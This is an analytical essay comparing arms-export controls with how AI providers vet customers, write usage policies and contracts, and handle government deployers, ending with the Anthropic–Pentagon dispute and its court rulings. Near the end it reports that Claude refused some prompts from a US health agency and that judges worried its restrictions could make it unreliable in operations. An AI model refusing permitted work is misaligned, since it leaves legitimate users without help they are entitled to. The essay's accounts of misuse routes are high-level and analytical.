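A real buyer that fills in its certificate truthfully may still be a police battalion that tortures prisoners. The Leahy laws, named after former US senator Patrick Leahy, bar the State and Defense Departments from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape. Officials at the embassy and in Washington check the unit, and often its commander, before the US provides training or equipment. Assistance can resume if the foreign government takes adequate steps to deal with those responsible.

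Vetting units lets the United States help a country's coast guard while refusing its riot police. But the laws apply to assistance, and generally not to weapons a government buys with its own money. They also depend on knowing which unit will get the equipment, and a newly formed unit has no record to check. For sales between governments, the supplier's own records may be incomplete too. GAO found in 2025 that the State Department had no readily available information on how well its partners had kept earlier agreements, and the department has approved sales while investigations of the recipient were still open.

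An AI provider could adopt the principle for its largest contracts with little effort. A ministry of the interior is too broad to judge as a whole, since it may run both the fire service and the secret police. The provider would learn far more by asking which department will use the model and what that department has done before.

### Judging the risk

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to consider how a recipient might use arms before authorising a transfer. Article 6 prohibits a state from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or one where it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the recipient could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian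 or human rights law, or an act of terrorism, among other harms. The state must also consider measures that would reduce the danger, such as joint programmes or promises from the recipient. It must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

The treaty does not define "overriding", so a government can argue that the benefits to peace and security outweigh a risk it admits is serious. European Union rules set a firmer standard, a "clear risk" of serious violations. The Dutch government says its officials look at the nature of the goods, the end use and the situation in the destination country, and reject an application where they find a clear risk.

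Litigation over Dutch parts for the F-35 has tested what that standard requires. As the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) recounts, the trade minister granted a permanent licence in 2016 that allowed deliveries to Israel, among other countries. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the minister reassessed the licence and let the exports continue. The campaign groups Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued and lost at first, but on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop the exports. The state removed Israel from the licence and appealed.

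On 3 October 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence again, this time asking whether there was a clear risk. It also held that the appeal judges should not have answered that question themselves, because courts must show great restraint in matters of security and foreign policy. Courts can tell a minister which question to ask and review the answer afterwards, but the minister must judge the risk first. The government told parliament that month that a reassessment could weigh only the treaty and EU criteria, not wider foreign policy interests.

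Israel has stayed off the licence since. In a letter of 14 November 2025, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), ministers kept the exclusion, explaining that a ceasefire was only a month old and it was too early to judge whether it would last. They promised to reassess within six months. According to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026), they did so in mid-May 2026 and kept the exclusion again, with the next reassessment due within six months. The claimants say in PAX's *Crucial victory* that the government had recognised a continuing clear risk, but the ministers did not go that far in their November letter. A member of parliament asked to see the government's assessment, criterion by criterion, rather than only its outcome. The court's order did not affect exports of F-35 parts to other countries.

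According to the ruling, Dutch law did not require the minister to reassess the licence, but once he chose to, he had to apply the proper test. He would therefore have been on safer legal ground if he had never reassessed it. The treaty has the same weakness, since Article 7 only encourages a state to reassess an authorisation when new information arrives. AI providers shouldn't treat reassessment as optional, especially if they host their models and can reconsider an approval at any time.

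### What AI providers ask for

Most people who open an account with an AI provider give an email address or phone number and, if they pay, card details. This information helps the provider block automated sign-ups and recognise banned customers who come back, but it reveals almost nothing about what a customer plans to do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from paying with stolen cards, automating account creation, returning under another account after a ban or reselling access without permission. But a dishonest customer can agree to these terms as easily as GAO's front company signed its end-user agreements.

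Rules about supported regions are the bluntest kind of vetting. A provider lists the countries it serves and refuses customers everywhere else, including harmless ones. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its rule to companies more than half owned from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate, because a customer's location was a poor guide to who controlled it. Location is also easy to fake. Several of the weapons developers that Anthropic describes hid their location by routing traffic through other countries, and one in China posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Others used resellers or false accounts.

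Some providers ask for stronger proof of identity when a customer wants more access or when activity looks suspicious. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted certain advanced models through its API, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification, in certain cases as part of platform integrity checks. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent some requests that looked like possible cyber misuse to a less capable model, and users could regain full access by verifying their identity. This approach burdens only a small group of customers, but proof of identity does not show what a customer intends to do with the model.

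Providers go further in trusted access programmes, where they withhold a risky capability from the public and give it only to customers who apply and pass a check. Anthropic runs two, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. Successful applicants get "adjusted safeguards", so the automated filters interfere less with their work, but the rules on use stay the same. For example, a security tester still needs permission from the owner of the system being tested, and nobody may design a biological weapon.

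OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gave approved users help with defensive security work that the filters might otherwise have blocked. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only tier. For biology, OpenAI introduced a special access programme with GPT-5 in 2025. The company offered a less restricted version of the model to selected institutions after reviewing their credentials, security controls and planned use.

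Google has used application forms for particular tools. In 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. Academics can apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, if they accept terms that rule out commercial use. Google DeepMind decides who gets the weights. Supplying AlphaFold 3 this way is closest to an arms delivery, because the researcher receives a copy that Google can't switch off.

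### What a request in biology reveals

Providers could avoid much of this trouble if they could tell from the request alone whether someone meant harm. Five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest that in advanced biology they usually can't. All five involved working scientists, none of whom asked for a weapon.

| Work that Claude was asked to help with | A benign reason for it | What else Anthropic learned | Response of the safety filter |
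|---|---|---|---|
| A grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | Better vaccines and treatments | The work would take place at a military research institute | Blocked |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain | A credible institution, but a user in an unsupported region with a disguised identity | Blocked on stronger models, so the user turned to the weakest ones |
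| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Learning to weaken a virus | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Allowed |
| An atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | New painkillers and antidepressants | A state-supported programme, in a place where compliance assessments had raised concerns about that class of toxin | Largely allowed |
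| The redesign of several toxins | Mostly therapeutic aims | A national programme, and a request to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports | Largely allowed |

The third case best shows the difficulty. The applicant proposed to find viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences against viruses, and to confirm that deleting such a gene made the virus milder in mice. The same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve the gene's effect or transfer it to another virus. The filter let the request through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour. A stricter filter would have blocked the request, but it would also have blocked a good deal of ordinary vaccine research.

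A provider also cannot rely on the scientist's own account of what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them otherwise. A Biopreparat microbiologist could have filled in an end-user certificate in good faith and got it wrong, so a check on the individual would have missed the institution's purpose.

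This is why the context of a request mattered so much. In the chikungunya case, the filter had already blocked every exchange, but the content and the military institute together led Anthropic to investigate, and it uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists. In the toxin cases, where the filter did little, Anthropic banned the accounts because their owners had evaded its regional restrictions, which the science in the requests could not have revealed. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, and that a provider needs account and institutional signals and some retained data to run it.

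That conclusion calls for caution, partly because outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and most of the technical details, in part to protect scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. Institutional affiliation is also an ambiguous signal. The US Army runs an infectious disease institute whose work on dangerous pathogens is defensive, and a provider that treated every military laboratory as suspect would have to refuse it. Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An affiliation is therefore a good reason to ask a customer more questions, but not enough to conclude that the work is harmful.

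### Who gets shut out, and at what cost

Vetting often excludes people who are not dangerous. A freelance security researcher has no employer to vouch for her. A virologist at a small university may have no compliance office to answer a provider's questions, and one in an unsupported country may not be able to apply at all, even if she works on a disease that mainly kills people there. Large companies pass easily because they have lawyers and corporate credentials. The Dutch campaigners could ask a court whether the minister had used the right test, but a researcher rejected by an AI provider can usually ask only the provider to reconsider. Publishing the criteria and adding a second reviewer would fix part of this at modest cost.

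Vetting also raises privacy concerns. Identity documents are valuable to thieves, and companies sometimes lose them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. Some people, such as a journalist working under a hostile government, also have good reasons to use a model anonymously. Businesses have secrets to protect too. A drug company, for example, may not want a provider to keep its questions about an unpublished compound.

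Checking every customer would also be expensive, and nearly everyone flagged would be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 intend serious harm, and that its vetting catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would catch 90 dangerous customers and flag almost 10,000 innocent ones. At $30 a check, this would cost $30 million. If the provider instead vetted only the 5,000 customers who ask for a sensitive capability, and 50 of the 100 dangerous customers were among them, the same check would catch 45 of those, wrongly flag about 50 honest customers, and cost $150,000.

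The best reply to all three objections is to make the checks stricter for more dangerous capabilities. Somebody who wants help with a covering letter should need only an email address. Somebody who wants a model to find flaws in other people's software might have to prove their identity, and a laboratory that wants unrestricted help with dangerous viruses might have to name its biosafety officer and take a phone call. At that level, it would be practical for a provider to confirm, as Blue Lantern officials do, that the applicant exists, that it really made the request and that it will answer questions. GAO's front company would probably have failed such a check, since it had only a website and a mailbox.

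The bird flu case gives this approach some support. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but had to use older, weaker models because of the filters on the better ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly helped with clerical work on data analysis and study design. The company was judging its own product, but it had the conversations as evidence.

Vetting customers works less well when a competing provider requires less of them. After the chikungunya investigation, the platform's developer changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies. One provider's vetting still keeps its own model out of the work, but it may do little to stop the work unless other providers set similar conditions.

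Vetting works worst when the harmful project needs no special capability. A tool for tracking dissidents consists mostly of ordinary database code. The Russian group that used Claude to develop an attack drone swarm had nine accounts, eight of which did only everyday freelance work. The procurement manager in Moscow wanted price comparisons, spreadsheets and polite emails in three languages, and no provider could reasonably make customers apply for access to those.

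## Writing limits on use into policies and contracts

A provider cannot vet everyone who wants a spreadsheet or an email, but it can state in advance what customers must not use such output for. These terms tell honest customers where the limits are and give the provider grounds to act against dishonest ones, as long as the wording is clear enough to show a breach.

### An aircraft and some fighter jets

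American arms agreements can state the permitted purposes of a particular sale. The default list in the Arms Export Control Act is looser, since the meaning of entries such as "internal security" is easy to dispute.

GAO's 2025 review describes a case in which Pentagon officials reported that a foreign partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation, since the terms of the sale had left the limits on the aircraft's use unclear. It then sent the embassy a cable with instructions to clarify the requirements.

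In another case, a partner moved American-supplied fighter jets to bases that the United States had not approved and operated them from there. The State Department confirmed a security violation. This violation was easier to establish because officials needed to know only where the jets were and which bases had approval. Agreements can be just as exact about storage, down to the type of lock on a door. Suppliers usually care most about purpose, but purpose is much harder to write down because the same flight can be a border patrol or the start of an attack.

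### What Anthropic's policy requires

AI providers put many of their limits in a public usage policy, which forms part of the contract. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy applies to anyone who sends input to Claude, including through a cloud provider or another company's product.

The prohibitions in the first part of the policy apply to everyone, and some cover lawful work. Nobody may use Claude to design, modify or test weapons, or to write targeting software. The ban on selling weapons, however, covers only illegal sales, so a licensed gun shop could use Claude for its stock records. A licensed rifle maker could not use it to improve a trigger but could use it for payroll, because the policy restricts particular uses, not whole industries.

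The policy's surveillance rules ban tracking people without their consent through their location, online activity or associations, even if the data is old. They also ban using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. A separate clause covers building or improving surveillance tools, which matters because a programmer may ask only for help with code, as the operators in OpenAI's Peer Review case did. The exceptions include journalism and police officers' legal research, and Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers.

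The second part sets requirements for high-risk uses in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. If Claude ranks rental applicants for a landlord, for example, a qualified person must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the ranking, and remains responsible for it. The landlord must also tell the applicants that AI was involved, but doesn't have to say which model.

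A year earlier, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these duties to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, so a background-checking firm that sold rankings to landlords could have argued that it was exempt. The current wording covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

Some decisions in the person's favour need no human review. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full, but a human must review any reduction. Internal research and drafting are also exempt if they are not the final recommendation. A landlord could exploit this exemption by calling Claude's ranking "internal analysis" and having an employee approve it in two seconds. The policy requires the reviewer to "meaningfully" review the recommendation, but it doesn't define the word.

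The rules for machinery are more exact. When Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, which an engineer could check by unplugging a network cable. Something other than the model must enforce any limits on speed, pressure or dose.

Finally, users answer for the agents they build or deploy. An agent is a model that carries out a task by operating software. Suppose the background-checking firm tells an agent to confirm an applicant's address, and the agent logs into her email with a password it found online. The firm has broken the policy, even though nobody there chose that action. The rule is reasonable because the firm decided which tools the agent could use. But the firm cannot retrain the model, and the clause does not address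 the provider's share of the fault if the agent failed to follow a clear instruction.

### Four policies and a licence

Other suppliers set different limits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. The comparison here uses the April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, provides the licence for its open-weight model on its *Kimi-K3* page.

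| | Weapons | Surveillance | Duties concerning the deployer's own customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans design, testing and targeting software; bans sales only if illegal | Bans tracking people without consent and building tools for it | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; the policy also covers end users |
| OpenAI | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling, and real-time biometric identification in public | Firms that offer direct access to models need approval |
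| Google | No separate clause; general bans on violence and illegal activity | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | None in the policy itself |
| Microsoft | No separate clause; a general ban on harm | Bans persistent tracking without valid consent, and facial recognition for US state and local police | Must detect fraudulent users, control inputs and outputs, and provide a way to report abuse |
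| Moonshot AI | None beyond obeying the law | None beyond obeying the law | Copies must carry the copyright and licence notice |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would clearly prohibit a licensed company from using their models to help with a missile guidance system. The company could argue that Google's policy allows the work because lawful defence work does not facilitate violence. Microsoft's code forbids use in any manner that "can inflict harm", which would cover the missile but also many ordinary products. The Kimi licence would allow the work wherever it is legal.

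The policies differ just as widely on surveillance. Flock's ready-made prompt for profiling people with repeated arrests illustrates this, whichever model Flock actually uses. Anthropic's policy would prohibit it. OpenAI's would require the company's prior approval, because the purpose is law enforcement. Under Microsoft's code, a police force could argue that a single search is not "persistent tracking". Google's ban seems to apply, but Google could decide to make an exception if the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm.

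Microsoft's code is strictest for deployers that have their own customers. For some voice features, a deployer must notify its external users of the rules or make them accept binding terms, including that they may copy only their own voice. OpenAI used to check more before an application launched, but in November 2022, according to its changelog, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. The 2026 policy brings back prior approval for firms that let others use its models directly, but not for firms that only build a model into a product.

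Some open-weight licences restrict misuse. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model for violence or terrorism "or allow others to use" it that way, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes this policy a condition of the licence. But IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, lists Mistral 3, GLM-4.6 and the largest Qwen3 models among those released under unmodified Apache or MIT licences, which are standard software licences with no clauses on misuse.

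A publisher can also put a limit in the model itself, where it affects even people who never read the licence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights.

### How terms travel down the chain

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic's policy may cover the end users of other companies' products, but the false landlord signed up with the background-checking firm and may never have heard of Anthropic. To bind him, each company in the chain must require the next one to accept the terms and pass them on.

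Intermediaries often do this with a list of links. Databricks, a data platform that offers models from many companies, lists each model's licence and use policy and makes the customer responsible for complying with them. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software firm Optro, is a short table that points to the terms of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. To find out what it could do with Optro's product, a customer would have to read several documents by companies it had no direct dealings with and work out which applied to which feature.

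The cloud company may add its own rules. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that from June its code of conduct also covers models in its catalogue that Microsoft does not sell. A deployer may therefore have to satisfy both the model maker and the cloud company, and in practice follow whichever rule is stricter.

The same update removed the model makers' individual terms from Microsoft's main contract document and replaced them with a link to a documentation page. The old terms ran to several thousand words for each model maker, so the new arrangement is easier to read. But SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, notes that Microsoft can now change the documentation page between updates without formal notice, whereas changes to the terms used to appear in a monthly log with an effective date. A deployer could therefore break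 a rule that was added after it last checked.

Suppliers do not always pass down the terms that would protect the public. Databricks' terms for Kimi models forbid customers to build competing models with them or to remove Moonshot's notices. The Kimi K3 licence also protects business interests. Under it, a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to limit misuse, though the public licence does not require any such limits. Willison (2026) found that seven companies were already offering K3 in late July through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, so a customer that one of them turned away could try the other six.

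### Who bears the cost

Contracts also settle who pays when something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the deployer verifies its landlords. If it is false, the other party may have a claim. An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records to check whether a warranty is true.

An indemnity protects a provider only up to the amount the deployer can pay. If the background-checking firm with only $100,000 promised to cover any claim against the provider, the provider would still have to pay most of a $1,000,000 award. A provider that skipped its own checks because it had the indemnity would be poorly protected. The indemnity also doesn't help the victim if the law gives her no claim against the provider.

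Providers can indemnify deployers too. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft protects customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, as long as they use the required safety systems. According to SAMexpert, a customer that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, loses the protection for that model's output unless the model runs in Microsoft's OpenAI service with the required safeguards. This gives deployers a financial reason to keep the safety systems on. A provider could offer similar protection for misuse, covering part of a deployer's losses if the deployer had verified its customers and kept proper records.

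Other terms shift liability from providers to deployers. The Kimi K3 licence offers the model "as is" and excludes Moonshot's liability for any claim arising from its use. Microsoft's terms for one set of APIs make developers responsible for everything that happens under their access keys. This encourages developers to guard their keys, but the sentence does not distinguish between a developer who posted a key on a public website and one whose key was stolen by a skilled thief.

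Neither the four policies nor the Kimi licence gives the provider a right to inspect a deployer's records, so a provider that wants one has to negotiate it in a separate contract. Without that right, the provider may not learn that a deployer has stopped verifying its landlords until somebody gets hurt. Inspections cost money and expose other people's data, so a sensible clause would allow one after a credible complaint and make the deployer pay for it if it revealed a breach. The right may still be hard to use. Several American officials told GAO that fighting or the recipient's restrictions had kept them away from weapons stores they were supposed to inspect.

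### Three questions for a clause

A useful limit should let a third party tell a breach from compliance, and somebody must be able to observe the breach. The text should also state a consequence for a breach. Many clauses meet only some of these requirements.

| Clause | Could a third party tell? | Who could observe a breach? | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: no use that "can inflict harm" | Rarely, because so much could qualify | Unclear until someone decides what counts as a breach | Possible loss of access |
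| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US state or local police | Yes | Microsoft, if it knows the customer; the public, if purchasing records are open | Possible loss of access |
| Anthropic: a qualified person reviews high-risk recommendations | Mostly, apart from "meaningfully" | The deployer | A warning, restrictions or loss of access |
| OpenAI: firms offering direct access need approval | Yes, from OpenAI's records | OpenAI, if it spots the service | Possible loss of access or other penalties |
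| Google: no tracking people without consent | Only in clear cases | The deployer; Google may see the requests but seldom the consent | None in the policy itself |
| Moonshot AI: large sellers of access need an agreement | Yes, from company accounts | Moonshot, when a seller advertises | The licence depends on it |

The clauses that do best concern who the customer is or whether it has an approval, much as the fighter jets' location was easier to judge than the aircraft's purpose. Rules about purpose need supporting detail. Google's policy forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", which leaves open what counts as tracking and how anyone would prove consent. A contract with a background-checking firm could say instead:

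> The customer must not use the service to find an identifiable person's home, movements or private accounts unless that person has agreed to the search in writing or a court has ordered it. For each search, the customer must record who ran it, when, and which consent or order permitted it, and keep the record for a year. If a complaint identifies a search, the customer must give the provider the record within five working days. A search without a valid record is a breach. After a first breach, the provider will suspend the customer's searches for people until the customer corrects the cause. After a second breach within a year, the provider will close the account. The customer must require its own users to accept these terms.

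An outsider could decide most disputes by checking whether the record exists. The provider would not have to read every customer's prompts, so the clause could work even under zero data retention. The deployer would also know what to expect after a breach.

The new version has drawbacks. The false landlord could forge a consent form, so the firm would need to confirm some consents with the person concerned. A search that nobody records or complains about would stay hidden. The clause would also stop a reporter from tracing a fraudster, or a family from looking for a missing relative, unless the parties added exceptions. Google's broad wording avoids some of these problems because the company can use its judgement.

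Providers can reasonably keep a general ban on harm alongside specific clauses, since nobody can list every future abuse. The general ban is enough to justify cutting off a customer who has found a new way to hurt people, but it is a poor basis for making a customer pay damages, because the customer can fairly say it had no way of knowing what the ban covered.

### Do policies mainly protect providers?

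A sceptic would say that providers write usage policies so that they can cite them afterwards, and there is some evidence for this. When Amnesty International raised concerns, OpenAI (2026) replied by citing policies that prohibit using its services for war crimes, torture or mass domestic surveillance, as well as safeguards in its models. A company can cite such a ban whether or not it has ever caught anyone breaking it. OpenAI has also criticised competitors for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work.

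OpenAI's policy bans weapons work in ten words but uses about 200 to restrict the use of its models to train rival ones. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, since a copied capability may arrive without the original safeguards. But the restriction also protects its business, and its detail shows that the company can write precisely when it wants to.

Even so, the policies have effects outside court. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the harms Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 closely matched those its policy prohibited. Anthropic used its policy as a standard when it tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests. A policy's wording can therefore influence what a model will do for people who have never read it. Providers also look for violations. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, automated systems scan API use of its Gemini models,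 and staff follow up on projects that remain suspicious.

Providers have also enforced their rules against customers. OpenAI closed the Peer Review accounts. In the toxin cases, Anthropic's regional restrictions gave it a clear reason to ban the users while the purpose of their research was still in doubt.

Enforcement is weakest for open-weight models because the publisher cannot see what others do with their copies. Llama 3.1 came with an acceptable use policy, but the Peer Review operators' code specified that model anyway.

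For hosted models, the sceptic's best evidence is that Anthropic and Microsoft do not promise to enforce their policies. Anthropic may warn or suspend a customer that breaks its policy, and Microsoft may cut one off at its sole discretion. OpenAI's policy lets a customer appeal against a ban. If a customer uses a model to trace a woman, she can report the misuse, but the policy does not oblige OpenAI to act on her report or tell her what it decided.

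## When the deployer is a government

Governments can lawfully do things that would be crimes for anyone else, such as tapping phones or killing enemy soldiers, so a usage policy written for the public suits them poorly. They also expect to decide how to use what they buy, within laws that they make and largely interpret. A provider therefore needs a stronger reason to limit a government's lawful use of its model than to ban a stalker from using it.

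### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic writes separate terms for some government agencies. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows it to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. In December 2025, the only example it gave was foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

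In its decisions about government agencies, Anthropic considers how well the model suits the job, what the agency may legally do, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company. It also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, which is sensible because a court or legislative committee can demand documents that a supplier will never see.

Outsiders could not have learned what Anthropic had agreed with the American military from its published policy. By January 2026, the military's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable in intelligence work, but it makes a provider's published policy a poor guide to what a state may do with the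 provider's model.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The military's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

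In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the emails became public at the end of June through one of the lawsuits that followed.

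Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could use them to compile a file on every owner.

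On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

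Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A day later Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in a memo, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

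Anthropic had no technical means of vetoing military operations, although Hegseth accused it of trying to seize that power. Once Claude is installed on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. Anthropic had given up the usual powers of a hosted provider, which left it in much the same position as a rifle exporter that has the buyer's signed promise but cannot inspect how the rifles are used.

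The Pentagon's best evidence came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. His alarm was understandable, because an officer tracking an incoming missile cannot wait for a software company to respond. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had put the question to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

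### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might covertly sabotage or subvert a system | The supplier might control or restrict how its product works, whatever its motive |
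| Do Anthropic's limits qualify? | No | Yes |
| Free speech and due process claims | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the wider bans | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors, and she did not require it to accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Lin objected to the punishment, which she concluded was retaliation against a critic. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons that the company's risk level had risen.

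The process was poor too. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures first, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Regulations also require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief. Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic instead, while he was negotiating with the company. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government's lawyers argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

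In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit interpreted the 2018 act, which is broader than section 3252. The act covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, while section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with no bad motive needed. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

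Henderson thought Congress wrote the law to stop deceptive saboteurs. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. This objection is serious because nearly every software licence restricts something. The majority's reading would also give contractors a reason to keep quiet about a product's weaknesses until after the sale, which would be bad for soldiers.

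The majority's strongest point is that Claude could be unreliable in military operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could cause this. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a refusal could do more damage during a battle.

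Some of the judges' concerns applied to every supplier, including those whose models replaced Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". These concerns are also Anthropic's reason for not letting Claude decide when to fire weapons. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on whether the government could trust Anthropic. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That concern is specific to Anthropic and reasonable for a customer that must plan years ahead, but a contract that fixed the limits for its whole term could have addressed it.

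### What remains in force

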